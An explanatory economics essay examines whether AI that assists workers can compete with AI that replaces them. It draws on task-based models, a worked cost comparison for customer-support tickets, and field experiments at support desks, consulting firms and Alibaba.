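# Does AI That Assists Workers Survive Competition with AI That Replaces Them? The Economic Evidence from Firms

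## What augmentation, automation and winning mean

A firm can use artificial intelligence to help an employee do a piece of work, or to do the work without the employee. Economists usually call the first augmentation and the second automation, and much of the argument about AI and employment concerns which will prevail. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that AI has as much potential to extend workers' expertise as to replace it, but that firms and AI developers both have reasons to neglect augmentation. Whether they are right depends partly on the facts and partly on definitions, because researchers use the same terms for different things. A claim that "augmentation is winning" may refer to software, how people spend their working day, or payrolls.

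### Tasks, jobs and the support desk

A customer-support desk is a good running example because companies have used both kinds of AI there. O*NET OnLine, an occupational database sponsored by the US government, lists thirteen tasks for a customer service representative. They include answering questions about products, keeping a record of each conversation, issuing refunds, judging whether a complaint is valid, and passing on unresolved grievances. About 2.8 million people in the United States held this job in 2024.

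| Term | Meaning | On the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A unit of work | Answering one ticket, meaning one customer's request |
| Job | A bundle of tasks | The representative's thirteen tasks together |
| Automation | A machine does a task, or part of one, that a person did before | Software resets a customer's password and no employee takes part |
| Augmentation | A person still does the task and a machine raises what that person can produce | Software brings up the right page of the manual while the worker writes the answer |
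| Partial automation | A machine does a share of the task and a person does or checks the rest | Software writes the whole reply; the worker corrects it |
| AI assistant | A system that suggests or drafts while a person decides and acts | A drafting tool inside the worker's inbox |
| AI agent | A system that carries out many steps of a task by itself | Software finds the order, checks the refund rules, pays the refund and writes to the customer |

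(Call centres also use "agent" for their human staff, so "support worker" is the safer name for a person.)

These distinctions are less firm than a table makes them look, mainly because tasks can be defined as broadly or narrowly as one likes. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes how advisers at the cosmetics company used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to send a customer a discount code. Now they type a prompt. This can accurately be called augmentation if the task is "look after this customer", which a person still does, or automation if the task is "enter a discount code in the system", which a machine now does.

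Jobs are even harder to classify as either automated or augmented. In *Beyond the Binary*, Sigelman, Francis and colleagues (2026) looked at the skills employers ask for in millions of job postings and found that the jobs with the most automation also had the most augmentation. We would expect this because a job is a bundle of tasks. A support worker can lose password resets to software and, in the same month, get a tool that speeds up billing disputes.

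Researchers also draw the line between augmentation and automation in different places. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a classification of tasks by country, counts a technology as augmenting only if its help "still reduces human labor input" on a substantial part of the task, which excludes general boosts to productivity. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the AI company Anthropic instead classifies conversations with its model Claude by how the user interacts with it. Checking one's work or learning from the model counts as augmentation, while handing over an instruction counts as automation. Percentages from the two schemes are not comparable, because the first is based on hours of labour and the second on the style of conversation.

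### How the tool works, how people use it, and how many people have jobs

What happens to workers when a firm adopts a tool depends on the tool's design and on at least two decisions by the employer: what to use the tool for, and how many people to employ once it is in use. Much confusion comes from assuming that the design alone determines the outcome.

Acemoglu and his co-authors illustrate the first decision with two cases. Empowerment Companion is a conversational assistant for cleaners. It reads the work order, guides the worker through each step, suggests a product for a stubborn grease stain, and checks the finished job by camera. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and his co-authors guess that the technology behind the two is not very different. Empowerment Companion is meant to support the worker, while Flex is apparently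 meant to control the worker. They add that they cannot forecast which model will win, and that employers might yet find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they ran it like Flex.

The same holds for general AI models. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 77% of the traffic from businesses that had built Claude into their own software showed automation, while conversations in Anthropic's chat product split almost evenly between automation and augmentation. On a support desk, an even smaller change can turn augmentation into automation. A drafting tool sends a reply only when a worker presses "send". If the worker always presses it without reading, the firm has automated its replies but is still paying the worker, and a manager will eventually notice.

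On the second decision, *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 21% of 275 service leaders told the research firm Gartner they had cut human staff because of AI, despite widespread expectations that it would shrink support desks. Those who had cut staff did so by 16.7% on average. If the other 79% cut nobody for that reason, the average reduction across all the organisations is about 3.5%, without allowing for their different sizes. Leaders' own accounts of why they cut staff are weak evidence of cause, but they do show why a count of firms using AI cannot replace a count of jobs.

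A tool can keep people in a task and still lower the pay for it. In their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that guides aircraft mechanics so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the repair. The airline might even hire more people, but it would no longer have to pay for a trained mechanic. The three economists therefore define "pro-worker" technology by whether it makes human expertise more valuable. They count technology as pro-worker without qualification only if it creates new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in *wtf is pro worker ai* that after reading the paper he was not sure anyone knew what pro-worker AI is. He has a point, at least about how hard the label is to apply. One of the paper's real examples is Schneider Electric's troubleshooting assistant for electricians. The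 three economists expected it to raise wages but had no data on its effect.

### "Labour-augmenting" means something else in growth economics

Economists who study growth have long used a similar word in a technical sense. They write a country's output as

Y = F(A_K K, A_L L)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and the two A terms measure how effective each is. Technology is labour-augmenting if it raises A_L. It then acts as though the country had more workers than it has. The formula is silent on who does which task.

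Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, argue that it is the wrong tool for describing automation for that reason. They order tasks by how large an advantage people have over machines, and machines do every task up to some point. Automation moves that point so that machines do more of the tasks. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks, and the productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when lower costs expand output. Wages can therefore rise or fall. On this account, the worrying machines are the "so-so" ones, which are good enough for a firm to adopt but barely cheaper than the people they replace. They displace as many workers as better machines would but expand output very little.

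Labour-augmenting technology in the technical sense looks much better for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that it raises the wage unless capital and labour are very poor substitutes, poorer than most estimates suggest. AI assistants are also said to augment workers, but this result does not show that they are reliably good for them, because it concerns the wage in an economy with a fixed supply of labour. Employment in a particular team could still fall.

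To avoid the mix-up, the August 2026 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) uses "complementary usage" where earlier versions had "augmentative". "Augmentation" on its own keeps the everyday sense from the table above. The paper, a Stanford study of payroll records, finds that declines in young workers' employment cluster where AI mostly substitutes for people.

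### How a tool that helps workers can cut their number

Suppose a contractor employs 100 support workers and sells resolved tickets to other companies. It gives its workers an AI assistant that lets each one resolve 15% more tickets a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gains in most workplace experiments at 15 to 30%, so the assumed 15% is modest. Suppose also that wages are the contractor's only cost and that competition forces it to pass the whole saving on to its customers.

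What happens next depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one percent. The algebra comes from Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. If each of L workers resolves A tickets, the desk's output is A × L. The price of a ticket is the wage divided by A, so a higher A means a lower price. The number of workers the desk needs is the number of tickets customers want at that price, divided by A. A rise in A therefore pulls both ways, because it brings in more tickets and reduces the labour in each one. If the elasticity is constant, the two effects combine into a single factor:

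change in employment = 1.15^(elasticity − 1)

| Demand elasticity | Price per ticket | Tickets sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | down 13% | up 7% | 93 |
| 1 | down 13% | up 15% | 100 |
| 2 | down 13% | up 32% | 115 |

The tool is designed to assist the staff, and they use it that way. Nobody on this desk has lost a task to a machine, but at an elasticity of 0.5, seven of them still lose their jobs. If the contractor kept the saving as profit instead of cutting its price, it would sell no more tickets than before and would need only 87 people.

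A trade's elasticity can also change. Bessen built his model to explain why employment in American cotton, steel and car-making grew for decades while productivity rose sharply, then shrank while productivity kept rising. A price cut brings in many new buyers when a product is expensive, but few once most people have as much of it as they want. Similarly, a company that now offers support only by email on weekdays might buy much more of it at a lower price, while one that already answers every query within the hour probably would not.

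If an AI agent replaces the assistant and resolves 13% of the tickets alone, at no cost, while people handle the rest at their old speed, the labour in an average ticket falls by the same 13%. The price also falls by the same amount, and the table stays the same. In this simple setting, headcount does not depend on whether the software helps with every ticket or resolves some of them alone.

The cost of the software matters. If the agent costs half as much per ticket as a person, the price falls by only 6.5%, and at an elasticity of 2 the contractor needs just under 100 workers instead of 115. The elasticity at which employment holds steady rises from 1 to slightly above 2. This is a small example of the "so-so" problem. An expensive assistant would have a similar effect. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) also finds job losses at an elasticity above 1, in a simulation where AI workers compete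 with people for positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 at 4 and by 0.3 at 8. AI ended up with about a third of the work in every case.

### Three things "winning" could mean

Most literally, assistance wins if it makes up the larger share of AI use. Testing this requires records of what people and firms do with AI, in business software as well as chat, sorted by a consistent rule. Each use should also be weighted by the amount of work involved. Otherwise, a conversation that improves one email counts as much as an instruction that closes a thousand support tickets. Even a perfect measure of use would not show what happened to people's jobs.

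A worker is more likely to care about employment. By that measure, assistance wins if firms that adopt assisting tools employ more people than they otherwise would have. Testing this requires comparing changes in headcount at those firms with changes at similar firms that did not adopt, because growing firms may be quicker to buy new software and would have hired anyway. The evidence also has to cover rivals, because a support contractor with a better tool can undercut them, take their customers and add staff even if total demand for support hardly changes. Employment could then rise at that contractor while falling across the trade as a whole.

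The hardest test is whether a firm that keeps people in the task can stay in business when its rivals use AI alone. Assistance could lead on use and employment today and still fail this test if an entrant with no support workers could sell an equally good answer for less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how this pressure might build. Each firm expects to gain market share by automating further than its rivals, but when all of them do it, the gains cancel out and the automation remains. Such a model can show that the incentive is coherent, but not that it is strong enough to matter in any real market. Showing that would take data on prices, market shares and closures in trades where both kinds of firm compete. The first step would be to measure the full cost of a resolved ticket, including mistakes, when it is handled by a person, by a person with AI, and by AI alone.

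## How a firm decides whether to keep a person in a task

Economists usually model the choice between a worker and a machine as a comparison of costs, made separately for each task. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that reduce the labour needed for production but require more capital, and found that only high-productivity countries adopt them. Such countries tend to pay higher wages, so a labour-saving machine saves more money there. A machine that does an hour of human work for $10 saves money where workers earn $20 an hour, but not where they earn $5.

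### The basic rule

A firm automates a task if

machine's hourly cost ÷ machine's output per hour < hourly wage ÷ worker's output per hour

A support worker who earns $30 an hour and resolves six tickets an hour costs the firm $5 per ticket. Software that resolved only two tickets an hour would cost less per ticket if it ran for under $10 an hour, so a worker who is faster than the machine can still lose the task to it. A firm may also keep people in a task for years after a machine could do it, because the machine costs too much.

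Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used this logic to explain what computers had done to American jobs. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to program them. In their model, output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computing power, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work. The model adds routine labour and computing power together, so one can replace the other unit for unit. Pay for routine work therefore cannot stay above the price of the computing that would replace it, and that price had fallen more than a trillionfold. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so cheap computing makes it more valuable. A lawyer's hour of argument is worth more after a thorough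 computer search of past cases.

The timing in the US data fits this account. Routine work began to shrink in the 1970s, mainly in industries that were computerising quickly, where it had changed little in the 1960s. The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks holds less well today. Autor and his co-authors' examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Software can now do both because it learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The cost comparison still applies, but having a skill that is hard to put into words no longer protects a worker much from being replaced.

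### Why barely cheaper machines do the most harm

A firm will buy a machine whether it saves 5% or 90%. For workers as a group, the size of the saving matters a great deal. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write the simplest version of Zeira's model as

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is general productivity, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines do. Workers receive a fraction 1 − α of all income, so the average wage is (1 − α) × Y ÷ L. When machines take over another task, 1 − α falls, which is the displacement effect, and Y rises, which is the productivity effect.

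Suppose workers receive 60% of total income, and machines then take over tasks that had earned them 1% of the total. The workers' share drops to 59% however good the machines are, but the gain in output depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace.

| Machine's cost as a share of the worker's | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | up 0.03% | down 1.6% |
| 50% | up 0.7% | down 1.0% |
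| 18% | up 1.7% | unchanged |
| 10% | up 2.3% | up 0.6% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" machines belong in the first row. In this example, the average wage rises only if the machine does the work for less than about a fifth of what the worker costs.

The table is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes a fixed amount of capital. Autor and Thompson (2025) note in *Expertise* that average wages generally rise with new technology if the stock of capital can grow. Even then, people whose tasks are automated can lose out while the average rises.

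With automation alone, Zeira's model implies that capital's share of income should keep rising, but Aghion and colleagues point out that the American share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible reason is that new tasks appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the demand for labour. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work may also create new kinds of expertise that earn a premium. A manager deciding whether a person or AI should answer a support ticket has little reason to consider these effects, since most of them fall on people outside the firm.

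### Adding a person with AI

In the basic model, each task goes either to a worker or to a machine. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, observe that much of the early economics of automation made the same assumption, although a firm can also give AI part of a task and keep a person for the rest. Their argument for partial automation rests on the rising cost of making AI more accurate. A simpler argument takes the AI's accuracy as given and counts the cost of its mistakes.

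Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare the full costs of a person and an AI agent, including risks. A person may make mistakes, miss work or quit, while an AI agent may be unreliable, break regulations or damage the firm's reputation. In their model, the firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper. Splitting the task evenly would cost the average of the two, which is more than using the cheaper one alone. The firm uses both only if they cost the same, or if something such as a legal requirement forces it to keep a minimum share of human work.

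That comparison has the person and the AI handling separate tickets. If they work on the same ticket, the pair has its own cost and its own error rate, and we can enter it as a third candidate. This gives a three-way cost test:

- person alone = wage × time to do the task + error rate × loss per error
- AI alone = price of the AI + error rate × loss per error
- person with AI = price of the AI + wage × time to check + error rate × loss per error

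This example applies the test to one support ticket, using invented numbers. The worker earns $30 an hour and needs ten minutes to answer a ticket from scratch or three minutes to check an AI draft. The AI costs $0.50 a ticket, and each error costs the firm $40. The worker alone gets 4% of tickets wrong, the AI alone 8%, and the two together 3%.

| | AI | Worker's time | Expected errors | Total |
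|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | $5.00 | $1.60 | $6.60 |
| Person with AI | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.20 | $3.20 |
| AI alone | $0.50 | – | $3.20 | $3.70 |

The pair wins. To see why, subtract the last row from the one above it. The firm keeps the person, rather than using AI alone, when

(AI's error rate − pair's error rate) × loss per error > wage × time to check

On these numbers, the worker costs $1.50 a ticket and prevents five errors per hundred tickets, which is worth $2.00 a ticket. The price of the AI doesn't affect this comparison, because the firm pays it with or without the worker. Cheaper AI can therefore lead a firm to stop using people alone, but it is no reason to stop having a worker check the AI's output.

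More accurate AI can change the firm's decision. If the AI's own error rate falls to 6% while the pair's stays at 3%, AI alone costs $2.90 a ticket. The worker then prevents $1.20 of errors but costs $1.50 in time, so the firm saves 30 cents a ticket by removing them.

The pair's unchanged error rate matters here. In the first case, the worker caught five of every eight errors, assuming the worker introduced none. At the same catch rate, the better AI would lower the pair's error rate to 2.25% and its cost to $2.90 per ticket, the same as AI alone. Checking a hundred tickets costs $150, which comes to $30 for each of the five errors caught with the weaker AI and $40 for each of the 3.75 caught with the better one. As errors become rarer, each costs more to find, so the firm would still eventually drop the person, because finding an error would cost more than leaving it uncorrected.

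### What can tip the test

In Banerjee and colleagues' model, if AI's full cost keeps falling while the human cost stays the same, a firm that has moved a task entirely to AI has no reason to move it back. But the human cost may fall too. Suppose AI alone has a 6% error rate and the pair 3%, as before, but a better screen layout lets the worker check a draft in two minutes instead of three. The pair then costs $2.70 against $2.90 for AI alone, and the person is worth keeping again. An assistant that shows the worker where each claim in a draft came from might therefore keep more people employed on the desk than one that writes better drafts.

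At those error rates, checking pays for itself only if an error costs more than $50. A botched password reset might cost the firm $5 and a mishandled billing dispute $200, so a sensible manager would automate the first and keep people on the second. To do this, the firm has to sort the requests in advance. If the software does the sorting, the firm also has to count the cost of its sorting errors.

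A firm counts only the losses it bears itself. Suppose that with the weaker AI, which has an 8% error rate, customers bear $15 of each $40 error without complaint. The worker's checking then saves the firm $1.25 a ticket in errors, less than the $1.50 the checking time costs. The firm removes the person, although keeping the person would be cheaper for the firm and its customers combined. Liability rules, refunds and the threat of losing customers shift some of that $15 back to the firm.

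Banerjee and colleagues spread the fixed cost of an AI system over every use of it, so the AI costs more per ticket at a smaller firm. Suppose the AI's $0.50 a ticket consists of $0.10 in running costs plus a $40,000 set-up cost spread over 100,000 tickets. A help desk with only 10,000 tickets would pay $4.10 a ticket. With the original error rates, AI alone would cost $7.30 a ticket, the pair $6.80, and the person alone $6.60. The smaller desk should do without the AI, at least until a supplier sells it a ready-made system without the set-up cost.

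### How automation changes the pay for what is left

So far the wage has been fixed at $30 an hour. But automating part of a job can change what the rest of it pays, and Autor and Thompson have a theory that predicts whether that pay rises or falls. They assume that tasks can be ranked by the expertise they require, and that a worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it. They also assume that whoever holds a job must do all the tasks in it that machines don't. Under these assumptions, the hardest remaining task determines who can hold the job.

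If machines take over the easy tasks in a job, workers spend more time on the hard ones, and the job pays more but fewer people are qualified for it. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, which pushes pay down.

Autor and Thompson's main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Both lost routine tasks, but the ones accounting clerks lost were mostly simple, such as basic bookkeeping, and they kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost many of their more skilled tasks and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

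| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation.)

Autor and Thompson checked whether the pattern in these two occupations held across 303 occupations. They scored a task as more expert if its official description used rare words specific to a particular field, and compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in a job's expertise was associated with about 1.8% higher pay and about 5% lower employment over a decade. Holding expertise constant, a 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 14% higher employment.

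The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on employment. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson predicted each job's change in expertise from its routine tasks in 1977, which computers were likely to take over. Pay moved as the theory predicts. Employment did so clearly only after they dropped four occupations in which it had collapsed, including telephone operators. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms already had all the accounting they wanted. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand is elastic. They also could not tell with confidence how much of the change in pay went to people who stayed in a job and how much came from different people holding it.

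Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the idea to AI and argue that its effects will depend on which tasks it removes as well as how many. If an AI agent takes over password resets at a support desk, workers are left with the harder billing disputes, and their pay should rise. If an AI assistant supplies all the product knowledge, workers' pay should fall because almost anyone could do the remaining work.

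These changes in pay affect the three-way test. If the remaining work needs a specialist at $45 an hour, three minutes of checking costs $2.25. That is more than the $2.00 of errors it prevents, so the firm would use AI alone even with the weaker AI. If someone on $20 an hour can check just as well, checking costs $1.00, and the firm keeps the person even with the better AI. An assistant that makes the work easier may therefore keep people in the task by lowering what the firm has to pay them.

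### Jobs are bundles

The three-way test, like the basic task model, prices each task separately. Autor and Thompson object that the tasks in real jobs are not so easily separated. Standard task models assign each task to whoever can do it most cheaply, as though a firm could buy work by the minute. But most professionals file their own travel expenses, even though this doesn't require their training, because only the traveller knows why each expense was necessary.

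On the support desk, bundling tasks into one job can reverse the result of the task-by-task test. Suppose one worker spends three hours a day checking 60 tickets and five hours answering the phone. With the better AI, dropping the checks would free $90 of the worker's time and let through $72 of errors, so by that test AI alone is $18 a day cheaper. But if someone has to be there all day for the phone, the firm still pays the full wage. It saves nothing and loses $72 a day to errors, unless the worker can use those three hours for something more valuable.

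At a desk with 20 such workers, however, dropping the checks would free 60 hours a day, or seven and a half full-time jobs, and the firm could rearrange the phone shifts among those who remain. We should therefore expect bundling to protect people more in small teams than in large ones.

Bundling can also make job losses more sudden. If AI later becomes able to handle the phone calls too, the firm could save the lone worker's whole wage of $240 a day, and it will compare that saving with the cost of the errors in both tasks. A worker might keep both tasks for years after AI became the cheaper option for one of them, and then lose both in the same week.

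How much protection this gives depends on why the tasks belong together, which Autor and Thompson do not model. They suggest that splitting a job is costly because people have to communicate, or because the tasks have to happen in the same place or at the same time. AI might weaken the first reason, for example by writing a good summary of a case whenever one worker hands it to another. But the tasks left to people can also limit how much a firm produces, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of automation, and that limit would make the people who do those tasks more valuable.

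Autor and Thompson also assume that every job contains some tasks that machines cannot take over. They concede that the four occupations they dropped, including telephone operators, contradict this assumption.

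## Workers with an AI assistant compared with workers without one

The best-known evidence that AI assistants raise productivity comes from a company's customer-support desk. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support workers while their employer introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and workers could send, change or ignore them. Workers who had it resolved 15% more issues an hour on average.

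Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because managers might have given the tool to their keenest teams first. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors instead used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in workers' output after they got the tool with the change over the same months among workers still waiting for it. Suppose one group goes from resolving 2.0 issues an hour to 2.5 when the tool arrives, while the waiting group goes from 2.0 to 2.2. The method attributes 0.3 issues an hour, or 15% of the starting rate, to the tool, and the other 0.2 to whatever helped both groups, such as a clearer manual. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which a staggered rollout makes more plausible but doesn't guarantee.

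The gains went mostly to less experienced and less skilled workers, who worked faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites gains of 34% for novices and 14% on average, which come from an earlier version of the study.

The way the developers trained the assistant seems to explain these results. They started with a model of the GPT-3 generation, older than ChatGPT, and trained it further on past support conversations, including those of the top performers. The model could pick up what good workers did differently and suggest it to everyone else. In their first week, new workers therefore got suggestions that a colleague might have taken a year to learn, while the best workers were mostly told to do what they already did. This would also explain why Brynjolfsson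 and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle the common ones, and the model had seen too few examples of the very rare ones.

When the assistant went down, workers who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions closely. This suggests they had learned from it, since workers who were just passing on its answers should have fallen back to their old speed. Outages were rare, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

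### Writers and consultants in 2023

Two experiments from 2023 did much to show that assistants help office workers too, though both used models that are now out of date. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time than the group without it, and the quality of their work was 18% higher.

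Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked through 18 tasks on launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and scored roughly a third higher on quality than those without it. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed how the spreadsheet should be interpreted. The correct brand was chosen by 84% of consultants without AI, 71% of those with AI, and 60% of those with AI who had also received a lesson in prompting. The AI users' answers still scored higher for coherence.

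The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would go wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and files, and they chose the shoe tasks after checking that GPT-4 did well on them from simple prompts. The brand case therefore doesn't establish that AI can't manage without human judgment, though people often cite it as evidence for that. In the experiment, consultants relied on the AI for both kinds of task and often failed to notice when they shouldn't. The experiment did not measure how much of a consultant's work resembles each kind of task, and the proportions will have changed since 2023.

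### A person with AI against a team of two

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua also led the experiment behind *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), conducted at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, 791 professionals developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

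| | Average quality, compared with one person | Share of solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

(A gain of 0.37 standard deviations meant a score about 9.6% higher.)

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. The paper presents the AI as a new teammate, but a manager could equally conclude that the project now needs one employee instead of two. Adding a second person to someone with AI raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The second person may still be worth having if only the very best ideas matter, because pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, though that difference falls just short of statistical significance.

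Participants came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so about 37% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that human judgment is still valuable for choosing between ideas. It may be, but they did not test how well the AI would have chosen by itself. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's text in what they submitted, so it is also hard to say how much of the final quality was theirs. (Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved and had previously paid one of the researchers as a consultant.)

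### The assistant at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports probably the strongest field experiment outside programming to appear in 2026. Alibaba ran it in January and February 2024, so the technology is almost three years old. The participants were 5,940 support workers on the shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant for four weeks. The assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

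Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely as before to come back within three days with the same problem. The effects were small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Using them shortened chats by about 4%. Much of a support chat is also spent waiting for a seller or for approval of a refund, and the assistant gave workers no new ways to fix problems. The 1.1% is not directly comparable with the 15% in the earlier study, which counted issues resolved per hour, but it suggests that a 15% gain is far from guaranteed.

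Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into fifths by their earlier ratings. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the bottom fifth by 0.81 points, of the next by 0.19 and of the middle by 0.08. It had no clear effect on the fourth group and lowered the ratings of the top fifth by 0.28. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often. Workers in the top fifth used the assistant least, and the researchers found little sign that they trusted it too much. When they did use it, they seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats while the first customer waited.

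I trust the direction of these effects more than their size. If we take the fourth group's effect as zero, the five effects average about 0.16 points, roughly four times the whole-sample effect.

### The missing comparison with AI alone

All these experiments compare workers who have AI with workers who don't, but a firm deciding whether to keep a worker needs to compare a worker who has AI with AI alone. In the earlier support-ticket example, a worker with AI cost $3.20 a ticket, $3.40 less than a worker without it. An experiment on that desk would show the same saving whatever AI alone cost, but the firm should keep the worker if AI alone cost $3.70 a ticket and not if it cost $2.90.

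Researchers had practical reasons to leave AI working alone out of their comparisons. Few companies would let untested software serve their customers, and early models could not look up an order or pay a refund. But including it has sometimes changed the conclusions.

In the working-paper version of the writing experiment, Noy and Zhang also had the judges grade raw ChatGPT output. The professionals who used ChatGPT scored no higher than ChatGPT did alone. Of those given access, 68% said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and those who spent longer on the text after pasting it in got no better grades. Although ChatGPT helped the writers, the experiment found no sign that they improved on its output. However, the tasks were short and self-contained, so participants had little of the inside knowledge that someone writing a press release for their own employer could add.

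Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, compared people assisted by AI with AI working alone. They asked 296 people to improve simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Other participants were willing to pay an average of 37 cents to play one of these games instead of the basic version, but they would pay 47 cents when a second AI model had written the instructions with no person involved. Four in five of the human designers did not otherwise use AI for coding or software, so the first result alone would have looked like a clear success for augmentation. The AI got only one attempt and could not test the result, while people had three rounds of changes and played the game between them. A further 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI. Telling players which games a person had designed made no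 difference to what they would pay.

This was an online experiment with tiny payments and a few minutes' work on each game, so we can't infer from it how a games studio would fare. The closest evidence from inside a firm is another experiment at Alibaba, in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 support workers, 302 of whom were randomly chosen to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard requests. The agent finished 35% of its chats without anyone stepping in. Those chats took 65% less time than similar chats handled by people, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but customers rated the service 0.86 points lower out of five.

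Whether the person was worth keeping in those chats depends on how much unhappy customers cost Alibaba, which the experiment did not measure. The comparison is also not a proper test of AI alone, even though the researchers matched the chats on characteristics such as the type of problem. The chats the AI agent handled alone exclude every case in which it got stuck or the customer became angry enough for a person to take over, and a firm with no people would have to count those cases too.

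### Fixed staffing and unmeasured profits

The experiments also provide little evidence about employment, because the researchers changed only the tools, not the number of workers. The first experiment at Alibaba lasted four weeks, after which every worker got the assistant. A firm might take much longer to decide how many people to hire. A 15% gain in output per hour is compatible with every outcome in the earlier demand table, from 93 workers to 115.

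None of the main results measures profit, either. Issues resolved, essay grades and customer ratings leave out the price of the software and the cost of introducing it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) comes closer. It measured sales in experiments on seven uses of AI at an online retailer, keeping the rest of the workflow as fixed as possible. One experiment tested a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Customers without it got an automatic message that no one was available, because the retailer saved its human staff for problems after a sale. Any extra sales from the chatbot therefore came from work that nobody had been doing, so they are weak evidence about what happens when AI and workers compete for the same task.

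Studies that keep the workflow fixed may also understate what AI can do for a firm. There is little evidence on whether gains on single tasks add up to better performance for the whole firm, according to *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 startups. The researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganised production around AI, and those startups found 44% more uses for it than the others. Reorganising could favour either assistance or replacement, since a firm might give its support workers more interesting cases or find that it no longer needs most of them.

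### Why large gains for novices are ambiguous

The large gains for novices suggest that someone without years of experience can do a job that used to require it. But they may not be good news for workers, because similar gains would appear if every worker on a desk simply forwarded the AI's draft. Everyone's work would then be exactly as good as the AI's, so the weakest workers would improve a lot and the best would get worse. Both support-desk studies found roughly this pattern. If the assistant instead multiplied each worker's skill, we would expect the best workers to gain the most.

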